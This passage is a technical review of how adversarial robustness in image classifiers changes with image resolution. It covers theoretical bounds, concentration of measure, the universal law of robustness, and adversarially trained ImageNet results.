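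In simulations, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step and favours a small ℓ1 norm. They also used gradient descent to train a "diagonal" network, in which each weight is expressed as a difference of two squares. This leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged but makes gradient descent favour a small ℓ1 norm too. With dense weights and dense data, all three methods generalised about equally well without attacks. Under attack, when there were few training examples, the robust generalisation gap was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for the other methods, a bigger difference than the bounds would imply. When only four of the true weights were non-zero, gradient descent generalised worse even without attacks, and attacks widened the difference.

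Their results for neural networks differ from those for linear models. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In a linear model, sign descent favours a small ℓ∞ norm, which is worse than a small ℓ2 norm according to the bounds. In a network with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart with a budget of 0.2, sign descent beat gradient descent by 4.1 percentage points in robust test accuracy. Both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits, but only gradient descent showed robust overfitting. In convolutional networks, gradient descent generalised better, and the choice of algorithm mattered more with fewer training images and larger budgets.

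So the training algorithm affects how well robustness generalises, but the linear theory doesn't predict which algorithm is best for a deep network. Tsilivis and colleagues also kept the image size fixed in these tests.

### Models with exact solutions

Bounds limit how large the error on new inputs can be, but for some simple linear models, researchers can calculate the error itself as d and the number of training examples grow together. These calculations usually assume normally distributed inputs, which may be less restrictive than it seems. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) cites evidence that the errors of high-dimensional linear models on real datasets often match their errors on such simple distributions.

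*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) studies a classifier that learns a linear rule from examples. It counts only "consistent" attacks, which change the classifier's answer without changing the score under the true rule. The restriction matters because in this model an unrestricted attacker could often cross the true boundary with a small perturbation, which would change the correct answer too.

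A consistent ℓ2 perturbation can use only the part of the learned weights that is orthogonal to the true weights. If the angle between the two weight vectors is A and the perturbation's length is a fraction ε of the typical image's length, the probability that a successful attack exists is the probability that a standard normal value lies between −ε√d·sin A and +ε√d·sin A, where d is the input dimension. With ε = 0.01 and an angle of 60°, this is 37% at d = 3,072 and 99.9% at d = 150,528. At an angle of 8°, the probabilities are 6% and 41%. For any fixed error in the angle of the learned weights, the probability approaches 100% as d grows.

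More training data makes the angle smaller. Vilucchio and colleagues note that even the best possible learner has an error that shrinks only in proportion to d/n and never reaches zero (for weights that can take any value). In this model the error rate is proportional to the angle, so for small angles the attacker's advantage is proportional to ε√d·(d/n). Keeping it constant would take a number of examples that grows as d^1.5. The different assumptions therefore lead to very different data requirements for the same increase in image size:

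| Assumption | Growth in training examples | From d = 3,072 to d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied pixels, with each weight shared evenly among the copies | none | 1 time |
| Two classes with noise that grows as d^(1/4) | √d | 7 times |
| Bound for ℓ∞ attacks with a fixed ℓ2 limit on the weights | d | 49 times |
| Normally distributed images, consistent ℓ2 attacks, best learner | d^1.5 | 343 times |

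The last case is so demanding because every added pixel is independent of the others and adds a weight to learn. Neighbouring pixels in photographs, however, are strongly correlated. When Vilucchio and colleagues concentrated more of the variance in a few directions, attacks became less likely to succeed, although classifiers relying on low-variance directions remained more vulnerable than those relying on high-variance ones.

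They also calculated the outcome of training when n and d grow in a fixed proportion. Ordinary and robust training then both lead to an angle that does not depend on d, and the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on a given share of images shrinks as 1/√d relative to the image. The calculation has a non-trivial answer only if the training budget shrinks at the same rate, so the model doesn't cover adversarial training with a fixed budget per pixel. The errors fell as n/d rose, and the error from consistent attacks fell faster than the total error under attack.

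In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) followed ℓ2 adversarial training step by step for data from one or two normally distributed classes. As the input dimension d grows, random differences between training runs fade and the error under attack follows a predictable curve. For least-squares regression, adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary training with an ℓ2 penalty and a learning rate that both change during training.

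In that setting the penalty suits ℓ2 attacks, which exploit a large ℓ2 gradient norm. But the model cannot explain a difference between training and test images, because each step uses a new example, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. The ℓ2 limit on the attack also stays constant as d grows, so the change per input value shrinks as 1/√d, provided the inputs keep a similar variance. The error under this limit can therefore stay stable even if sensitivity to a fixed change per pixel grows.

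### Would more training images help?

At a fixed image size, more data seems to help. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robust accuracy on standard benchmarks had stagnated, and that the few advances relied mainly on extreme amounts of synthetic data, citing 2023 work by Wang and colleagues as an example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connect the gap they found between training and test gradients to the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs more data. As an alternative, they suggest designing the network so that its gradients have less freedom.

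However, more data could improve robustness equally at every image size without changing how sensitivity grows with d. Testing whether the amount of data affects this growth would require varying the number of training images and the resolution together.

The existing resolution experiments give conflicting hints. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the same pictures at every size, with fewer than 16,000 training images in each collection. If the need for data grows with d, their networks had less of the data they needed as the images got larger, which could explain some of the decline in robustness. In their 12-class ImageNet experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used the same number of photographs at every size, about 80,000, but PGD training achieved higher accuracy at equal vulnerability on the larger images. The added detail evidently outweighed any extra need for data, at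 least against the very small perturbations in that test.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured robustness on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared training and test images, but they used enlarged photographs, which contain no extra detail. A direct check would be to measure the smallest successful perturbation on both training and test images, using real photographs at each resolution. If adversarially trained networks tolerated the same change per pixel on training images of every size, but tolerated less on new images as size increased, poor generalisation would be the main cause of the growth in sensitivity. If their tolerance fell just as fast on the training images, the growth would have another cause, which more data alone would be unlikely to remove.

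## Limits that hold for any classifier or any network of a given size

Adversarial training cannot remove the growth in sensitivity if no robust classifier exists for large images, or if one exists but a network of ordinary size cannot represent it. Researchers have proved limits of both kinds, but the proofs rest on assumptions about the images that do not seem to hold for photographs.

### Concentration of measure

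In an image of pure noise, each of the d values is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Such images evenly fill the unit cube, the set of all possible images. A simple classifier might label an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√(12d), so it tends to be closer to 0.5 in larger images. The shortest ℓ2 attack on a dark image raises every value by the gap between the average and 0.5, and its length is √d times that gap. The two factors of √d cancel, so an image is typically about 0.29 from the class boundary, whatever its size.

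About 99.7% of noise images lie within three times that distance, or 0.87. By comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 for a 32×32 colour image and 388 for a 224×224 one. A perturbation of length 0.87 changes each value by about 4 grey levels in the smaller image and 0.6 in the larger one.

This effect is a case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that fills half the space is close to almost every point, whatever the set's shape. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues quote a standard bound for the unit cube, where at most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the volume lies further than ε from such a set. The bound is about 4% at ε = 1 and less than four in a million at ε = 2.

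### The theorem for the unit cube

Shafahi and colleagues applied this to classifiers in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. Their Theorem 2 concerns a class of images and any classifier that gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

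Here U is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. It is 1 if the class fills the cube evenly, and 1,000 if the class fills a thousandth of the cube evenly. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The classifier gives other labels to at least half of the cube.
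2. By concentration of measure, almost every point in the cube is within ε of that half. Only a sliver of the cube is safe from attack.
3. The class can place at most U times the sliver's volume in probability there.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee is 99.3%. If the attacker may change each value by a fixed amount c, then ε = c√d and the exponent becomes −πc²d. If U stays bounded, the guarantee approaches 100% as the image grows, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images.

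The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. The same formula applies with ε as the ℓ∞ budget, but at 8 grey levels it gives a negative number even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a better proof could not improve this much, because some sets nearly reach the bound. For example, a classifier could label noise images by whether one value is above 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack of 8 grey levels fools it on about 6% of images at every size. An ℓ2 attack with the same average squared change has a total length of 1.7 for a 32×32 image. It can put all of that length into the one value and fool the classifier every time. The theorem could therefore explain why sensitivity grows with d under ℓ2 attacks, but not under the ℓ∞ attacks that most adversarial training uses.

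### Classifiers that make a few mistakes

Other proofs start from the mistakes a classifier makes without any attack. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with two classes in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). The inputs in each class lie on a sphere, and the two spheres have the same centre but radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly by measuring the input's length.

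Their Theorem 5.1 states that if a classifier misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√d. With a 1% error rate, the distance is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. To keep it at 0.10 when the dimension rises from 500 to 2,000, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate from about 1.3% to about four in a million. Because the sphere's radius stays at 1 as the dimension rises, a fixed distance on it corresponds to a fixed change per pixel in an image.

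Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found a mistake at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no mistakes.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates strongly enough, including spheres, cubes, normal distributions and any data made of independent parts. If a classifier has a constant error rate on data with d independent parts, an attacker can turn almost any input into a mistake by changing only about √d of those parts. The proof applies concentration twice, first to show that half of the space is near a mistake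 and then to show that nearly all of it is.

Adversarially trained networks misclassify many clean images, about 13% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Whether photographs behave like points on a sphere remains an open question, which Mahloujifar and colleagues left to future work.

### Classes that occupy tiny volumes

The cube theorem may guarantee nothing for large images if U grows with image size, a limitation described in the paper that proved it. For a change of 4 grey levels per value in a 224×224 colour image, the guarantee is lost once U exceeds about 10⁵². A class can reach that value with only a slight restriction in each direction. If it varies over 99.92% of the available range in each of the 150,528 directions, it fills only about 10⁻⁵² of the cube, so its U is at least about 10⁵².

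Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that, for inputs scaled to have length at most 1, a classifier can be robust to ℓ2 attacks of size ε only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input dimension d. The safe images of a class are those left after removing a layer of thickness ε from the region with that label, and in high dimensions nearly all the volume is in that outer layer. For example, removing a layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 0.9^d of its volume, which is about 10⁻¹⁴¹ for d = 3,072.

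Pal and colleagues call such classes "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", because concentration of measure describes nearly the opposite, where probability spreads over the whole space.

Localised classes are not enough for robustness, because two classes could share the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that an image from one class rarely lies within 2ε of another class's set. A robust classifier then exists, which gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set.

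A counterexample to the impossibility theorems is a class packed around one point P on a sphere, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat cut through the sphere separates the two classes, and an attack of size 0.01 causes errors on only about 10% of the packed class, in any number of dimensions. The density at P is infinite, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for the packed class.

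### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real image classes occupy. For each class, they fitted the smallest box that contained every image, with its sides along the directions given by principal component analysis. Their index λ is

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d

so e^(−λ) is the average (geometric mean) side length of the box, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average λ over the classes in each collection.

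| Collection | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 | All classes together, 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the average side falls from 45% of the pixel range at 32×32 to about 5% at 96×96. The volume would shrink exponentially with d even if λ were constant, and it shrinks faster here because λ also rises.

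The cube theorem gives a guarantee only if λ is below roughly π times the squared change per pixel. For a change of 4 grey levels, that limit is about 0.001. Every value in the table is hundreds of times larger, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these images. Shafahi and colleagues had suggested making the bound apply to data of zero volume by adding random noise to every pixel, which gives the data volume. But noise of up to 8 grey levels in either direction spreads the data over a width of only 16 grey levels in the directions where it did not already vary. That alone corresponds to a λ of about 2.8, still far above the limit.

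The exact values of λ are less reliable than this conclusion. A box with positive volume requires more images than dimensions, and a 96×96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, while a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each photograph, using flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression, to reach 30,000 images. The original photographs vary along at most 299 directions, so the width of the box in the other 27,000 or so depends on the choice of alterations. New photographs of the same seeds could easily fall outside the box, in which case the true λ is lower.

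Fitting the box to barely more images than dimensions also makes it too narrow. For independent, normally distributed images, this would raise λ by about 0.4 at 96×96 and by 0.03 at 32×32. That could explain part of the rise in the table, where λ rose by 1.4 to 2.1. The box is also too large in places, because it includes corners that no image comes near. None of these errors seems large enough to reduce λ several hundredfold.

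A rising λ is not evidence that larger images are safer. Enlarging images by copying pixels makes λ infinite, because the enlarged images have zero volume, but doesn't change their best possible robustness per pixel.

λ does not measure the separation between classes either. The box around all the VegSeed classes together is also tiny, with an average side of about 10% of the pixel range at 96×96, and the calculation does not rule out overlap between classes inside it. The concern is greatest for ResynthDB, whose classes are image generators that all received the same 100 prompts. Different classes therefore contain similar scenes, and the box for a single class is on average 79% as wide as the box for the whole collection. Robustness also fell fastest with resolution on ResynthDB, as one would expect if its classes were close together, but no one has measured the distances. Malekzadeh Goradel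 and colleagues consider checking separation generally intractable for real images.

Pal and colleagues point out that people classify ordinary photographs well despite small perturbations. This suggests that robust classifiers exist for such photographs, so the obstacle for large photographs of everyday objects is more likely to be representing or learning one.

### The universal law of robustness

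A network might be too small to be both accurate and robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of ℓ2 distance between two inputs. If a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d values each, then apart from constants and logarithms

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

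Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow, takes about nd. The law has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than a perfect knowledge of the underlying rule would allow. It must therefore have memorised some noise.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
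- The inputs have length of about 1 and satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. A mixture of several such distributions also qualifies.

The proof compares the number of available functions with the chance that a given one fits the data. Suppose the n examples have random labels of +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a single function with Lipschitz constant L cannot output both labels often, so the chance that it matches all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

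Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the law cannot be strengthened much. A function that stores all n examples and places a smooth bump around each one has about nd parameters, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. A function with fewer parameters can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions, but this brings the examples closer together and makes the bumps steeper.

To apply the law to images, we have to convert its scale. An image whose typical pixel value is r has length r√d, and dividing by this gives it length 1. On this scale, a change of c in every value has length c/r. The largest change in output that the law allows for is then at least

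(c/r) · √(nd/p)

With the number of training images n and parameters p fixed, sensitivity to a fixed change per pixel grows as √d, the same rate as in untrained networks. Convolutional networks commonly keep the same number of parameters as images grow, because they reuse their filters across the image. ResNet-50, for example, has about 25 million parameters at any image size. With the 12,000 training images of Food-30, its √(nd/p) rises from 2.4 at 64×64 pixels to 15 at 400×400. A fixed parameter count could therefore explain why sensitivity still grows with image size after adversarial training, and the remedy would be to increase the number of parameters in proportion to d.

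### Which dimension counts

That explanation assumes that d is the number of pixel values. If the images vary in far fewer directions, Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold with a smaller effective dimension, and they proved this for certain curved surfaces. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. With d = 40, √(nd/p) for the Food-30 example is 0.14 at every resolution, which is too small to limit the network. Haldar and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet photographs barely changed between 64 and 320 pixels per side, so if d is the intrinsic dimension, the law predicts almost no growth with image size.

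The effective dimension may be larger than these estimates, because it also depends on the scale of the data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a sphere of radius ½ behaves as if it had four times as many dimensions as a sphere of radius 1. Fine detail could have a similar effect in photographs, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Enlarging images by copying pixels multiplies all distances between them by the same factor, and scaling the images to length 1 removes that factor. The enlarged collection then has the same geometry as the original, so the law gives the same bound at every size. The growth in sensitivity that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured on enlarged photographs must therefore have another cause. Strong adversarial training removed this growth without extra parameters.

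In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of √(n/p), which does not depend on dimension, for any inputs of length at most 1. They argue that this bound fits practice better, because networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas the bound with isoperimetry would require about nd, or 150 million. They also proved that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d) for any model, however large. This bound falls as d grows and is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so it places no practical limit on image classifiers.

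Two more features of the universal law limit what it can explain. The Lipschitz constant measures a network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the average gradient can be exponentially small even when the law holds. A network could therefore obey the law and still be robust at nearly every test image. The law also concerns the fit to training data, and Bubeck and Sellke call its relation to robustness on new data an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two mathematically, but its Lipschitz bound for the general case is again of order n^(1/d).

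*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) examines, without assuming noisy labels, how large a ReLU network must be to classify every training image correctly throughout a ball around it. The required size depends on ρ, the radius of the ball divided by half the smallest distance between two images of different classes. For very small ρ, robustness requires no extra parameters. In general, when there are more training images than input dimensions d, some datasets require at least ρ²d neurons in the first hidden layer. If the same pictures are enlarged and the allowed change per pixel stays fixed, ρ stays roughly constant, so the required width grows with d. At ρ = 0.1, the minimum is 31 neurons for a 32×32 colour image and about 1,500 for a 224×224 one.

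Convolutional networks easily meet this requirement because they repeat each filter at every position, which gives them hundreds of thousands of neurons in the first layer. Kim and colleagues' result also concerns the hardest possible datasets, and photographs may be much easier.

### Do larger networks gain more from adversarial training?

At a fixed image size, capacity matters. Bubeck and Sellke cite MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. If the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, the universal law predicts that robustness requires one to ten million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the 60,000 that fitting the labels alone would suggest, though Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

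More recently, Lee and Chung (2026) counted the images that networks never learn to classify robustly. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, they trained 60 copies of each of four networks, using six forms of adversarial training with ten random seeds each. They then looked for training images that all 60 copies of a network got wrong and those that all 60 got right.

| Network | Wrong in all 60 copies | Right in all 60 copies |
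|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The smallest network persistently failed on almost six times as many images as the largest, and the same trend appeared on CIFAR-100. Larger networks can learn most of the images that the smallest one failed on, so faulty images or labels cannot be the main reason for the failures. However, the number of images that every copy got right did not rise with network size, so the larger networks were less consistent between training runs.

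Lee and Chung did not vary the image size. If enlarging the image without changing the network has the same effect as shrinking the network, more images should be persistently misclassified at higher resolutions. Counting them at several resolutions would test the capacity explanation directly.

Adding parameters does not always improve robustness. *GRAPE* (2026) cites an earlier study of adversarially trained networks in which reducing the capacity of the last stage sometimes improved it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks on vision models falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But those attacks used random noise, masks and common image corruptions, and the models were trained in many different ways, so the result is weak evidence of how adversarial training depends on network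 size.

Bubeck and Sellke also used their law to estimate that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. The largest robustly trained networks in 2021 had between 100 million and a billion. With the effective dimension of 40 that Bubeck and Sellke cite elsewhere in the paper, the law gives about 560 million parameters.

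## Results from large adversarially trained ImageNet models

Since Bubeck and Sellke made their estimate, researchers have adversarially trained ImageNet networks with up to a billion parameters. Some trained or tested the same design at several image sizes, usually with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 grey levels. At that budget, robust accuracy mostly rose with image size, whereas in the controlled studies, shrunken photographs were harder to attack than large ones.

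### One network trained at three sizes

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 224, 299 and 380 pixels per side, changing only the image size. They trained against a one-step attack with a random start and tested with 200-step PGD. Both attacks allowed perturbations of up to 4 grey levels. The networks used SiLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU.

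| Image side | d | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 150,528 | 69.7% | 42.3% | 39.3% |
| 299 | 268,203 | 70.9% | 43.8% | 38.2% |
| 380 | 433,200 | 71.6% | 44.1% | 38.4% |

The last column is one minus the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. It hardly changed while d nearly tripled.

A decline at the rates discussed earlier would have been easy to see. If the tolerated change per pixel had fallen as 1/√d, an attack of 4 levels on the 380-pixel network would have reduced accuracy as much as one of 6.8 levels on the 224-pixel network. Raising the budget from 4 to 8 levels lowered the 224-pixel network's robust accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, so 6.8 levels would lower it by about 17, to near 25%. At the slower rate of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the equivalent budget would be 5.1 levels, and robust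 accuracy would be about 35%. The 380-pixel network's measured robust accuracy at 4 levels was 44.1%.

With ReLUs the gain was larger, from 33.0% at 224 pixels to 36.9% at 380. Replacing the ReLUs with SiLU at 224 pixels still helped more than enlarging the images.

Xie and colleagues report only one network per image size, and √d varied by a factor of 1.7, compared with 6.25 in the 2026 study of shrunken photographs. They also checked the strength of their attack only at 224 pixels, where robust accuracy fell from 48.7% with five attack steps to 42.3% with 200. The attack may therefore have been weaker on the larger images.

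### Larger images at test time

Enlarging images only at test time can also help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports the best test size for eight networks trained at 224 pixels, and six of them gained 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points of robust accuracy. The most detailed results are for a base-size ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, under AutoAttack. The last three columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after the attack.

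| Test size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4 levels | Robust accuracy, 8 levels | Fooled, 2 levels | Fooled, 4 levels | Fooled, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% | 12.8% | 28.5% | 60.2% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% | 11.9% | 26.1% | 59.9% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 25.5% | 59.7% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 61.6% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% | 11.4% | 26.7% | 63.9% |

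With a perturbation budget of 2 grey levels, the attack became slightly less successful as the images grew. At 8 levels, twice the training budget, its success rate rose from 59.7% at 256 pixels to 63.9% at 320, and robust accuracy fell below its value at the training size. Pan and Zufelt found a similar pattern on ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224 pixels, using defences that clean the image before the network classifies it. Accuracy was higher on larger images under small budgets but dropped more steeply as the budget grew. With one of the defences, accuracy was still highest on the largest images at every budget.

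The ConvNeXt test uses the same weights at every image size, so it provides little evidence about the effect of training at each size. ConvNeXt also averages its final features over all positions in the image, which limits how much gradients can grow with image size. One would therefore expect sensitivity to grow little in this test, even if training on larger images does increase it. Part of the gain may also come from the size of objects in the image rather than from added detail. Training on random crops magnifies objects, so a larger test image may show them at a size closer to that in training.

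A network's first layers affect its robustness on larger images. A standard vision transformer splits the image into non-overlapping patches of 16×16 pixels, whereas a convolutional stem shrinks it in several steps with overlapping filters. Testing on larger images raised the robust accuracy of a small vision transformer by 0.2 points with patches and 1.2 points with a convolutional stem. Under ℓ2 attacks with a constant budget per pixel, the robust accuracy of networks with convolutional stems also stayed stable on images much larger than those used in training.

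### Training mostly on small images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues saved computation by training first on small images, which give a vision transformer fewer patches to process. This long first stage used a one-step attack. A short second stage used 224-pixel images and three-step PGD. The table shows how image size in the first stage affected a base-size vision transformer trained on ImageNet and tested with 20-step PGD at 4 levels.

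| Image side in first stage | Relative computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% | 27.8% |
| 160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% | 27.8% |
| 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 28.1% |
| 96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% | 28.7% |

Starting training on smaller images lowered clean accuracy but barely changed the attack's success rate. The second stage, on larger images, used a tenth as many passes through the data as the first. Resistance learned at 112 pixels therefore seems to carry over to images with four times as many values after a little more training.

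Without that extra training, a network trained only at 112 pixels reached 39.3% robust accuracy, compared with 52.5% with the second stage. The second stage uses a stronger attack as well as larger images, but the attack explains little of the difference, since robust accuracy still reached 50.6% when both stages used a one-step attack.

Wang and colleagues also tried hiding patches instead of shrinking the image. Hiding a random three quarters of the patches and keeping the rest at full resolution takes about as much computation as shrinking the image to 112 pixels, but it gave 46.5% robust accuracy instead of 52.5%.

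Wang and colleagues could not train the Swin transformer effectively on 112-pixel images without changing its architecture. Swin processes patches in windows of 7×7 positions, but an image of that size leaves only 3×3 positions at the last stage.

### The best results as of late 2026

Wang and colleagues' largest network, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4 grey levels. The best earlier network in their comparison, a Swin transformer trained at 224 pixels per side, reached 59.6% robust accuracy. During training, Wang and colleagues' network processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels per side, 38.4 million at 224 and finally 6.4 million at 336. About 99% of its training images therefore had a sixteenth as many values as the 336-pixel images.

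Most of these images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Because the images had captions instead of class labels, Wang and colleagues trained the network to match each adversarially perturbed image to its own caption rather than to those of other images. They encoded the captions with a frozen CLIP-style text encoder, so the classifier is in effect the image half of a vision-language model.

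Image size explains little of the improvement over earlier networks. In experiments where training always ended at 224 pixels, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 53.0% for a base-size network trained on ImageNet alone to 68.2% for a larger one that also trained on DataComp-1B. With a final stage at 336 pixels, the larger design reached 69.8% under AutoAttack, which is usually a harder test. But that version also trained against a two-step attack in its first stage, so image size was not the only change.

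The highest published accuracy under AutoAttack as of late 2026 appears to be 71.54%, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They emphasise synthetic training images and larger networks. Their lead of half a percentage point over Wang and colleagues is within the sampling error of the 5,000 images researchers usually use for this test.

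Comparisons under ℓ2 attacks are easier to misread because the usual ImageNet budget of 2 is the same for every image size. Wang and colleagues report results for a large ConvNeXt trained at 224 pixels and tested at 224 and 336. At the larger size, its robust accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.4% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 47.0% to 56.2% under ℓ2 attacks. But the ℓ2 budget allows a typical change of 1.3 grey levels per pixel value at 224 pixels and 0.9 at 336, so most of the ℓ2 gain could come from a weaker attack per pixel.

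### Why the controlled studies found a decline

The ImageNet networks probably differ from those in the 2026 study mainly in their training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as the label changed, which probably made the attacks weaker per pixel on larger images. Xie and colleagues used a budget of 4 grey levels at every size. The strongest training in the experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs used only 2.9 levels, and the growth in sensitivity had nearly disappeared there at a small fraction of one level. ResNet-50's almost constant vulnerability is what one would expect if training at the usual budgets has already removed the growth.

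This explanation applies to attacks within the training budget. Training against perturbations of 4 levels does not directly penalise mistakes that only larger perturbations can cause, so sensitivity to attacks of 8 levels could still grow with image size. The ConvNeXt results at 8 levels are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because that network was trained at a single image size.

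Added detail probably helps too. Between 224 and 380 pixels, ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points and its robust accuracy by 1.8. If the whole robust gain came from images that only the 380-pixel network classified correctly, about 95% of those images would have to withstand the attack, compared with 62% of all the images it got right. That is unlikely, because newly correct images are presumably borderline cases. More likely, the correct class's lead relative to the gradient also grew on images that the 224-pixel network already got right. This could come from larger leads, smaller gradients or both, and nobody seems to have measured them separately for these networks.

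The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. An attack of 4 levels succeeded on about a quarter of the images that the ConvNeXt had classified correctly, and on two fifths of those that ResNet-50 had. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead measured the distortion needed to succeed on 90% of such images. For the ConvNeXt that would take more than 8 levels, and larger images did worse under attacks of that size. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because in their study larger images were easier to attack at every success rate, not just at 90%.

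Larger images also take more computation, about 2.9 times as much for ResNet-50 at 380 pixels as at 224. But extra computation does not always make a network more robust. When Xie and colleagues trained the ReLU version at 224 pixels for twice as long, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points but robust accuracy fell by 1.8. Making the SiLU version three times as deep raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points, about twice as much as enlarging the images to 380 pixels did.

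Xie and colleagues suggest that larger images help both by letting the training attack find stronger adversarial examples and by increasing the network's capacity to represent its input. Stronger adversarial examples cannot be the only reason, because in their other experiments stronger training attacks raised robust accuracy but slightly lowered clean accuracy, whereas larger images raised both.

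ResNet-50 has the same number of parameters at every image size, so these results are also evidence against the idea that sensitivity grows because networks have too few parameters. If d in the universal law of robustness is the number of pixel values, the law's lower bound rises 1.7-fold between 224 and 380 pixels, but the network became no easier to fool. However, the law may not apply here, because the network did not fit its training labels closely. With ReLUs, its training loss was 2.71 after adversarial training, compared with 1.22 after ordinary training.

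### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores are hard to compare

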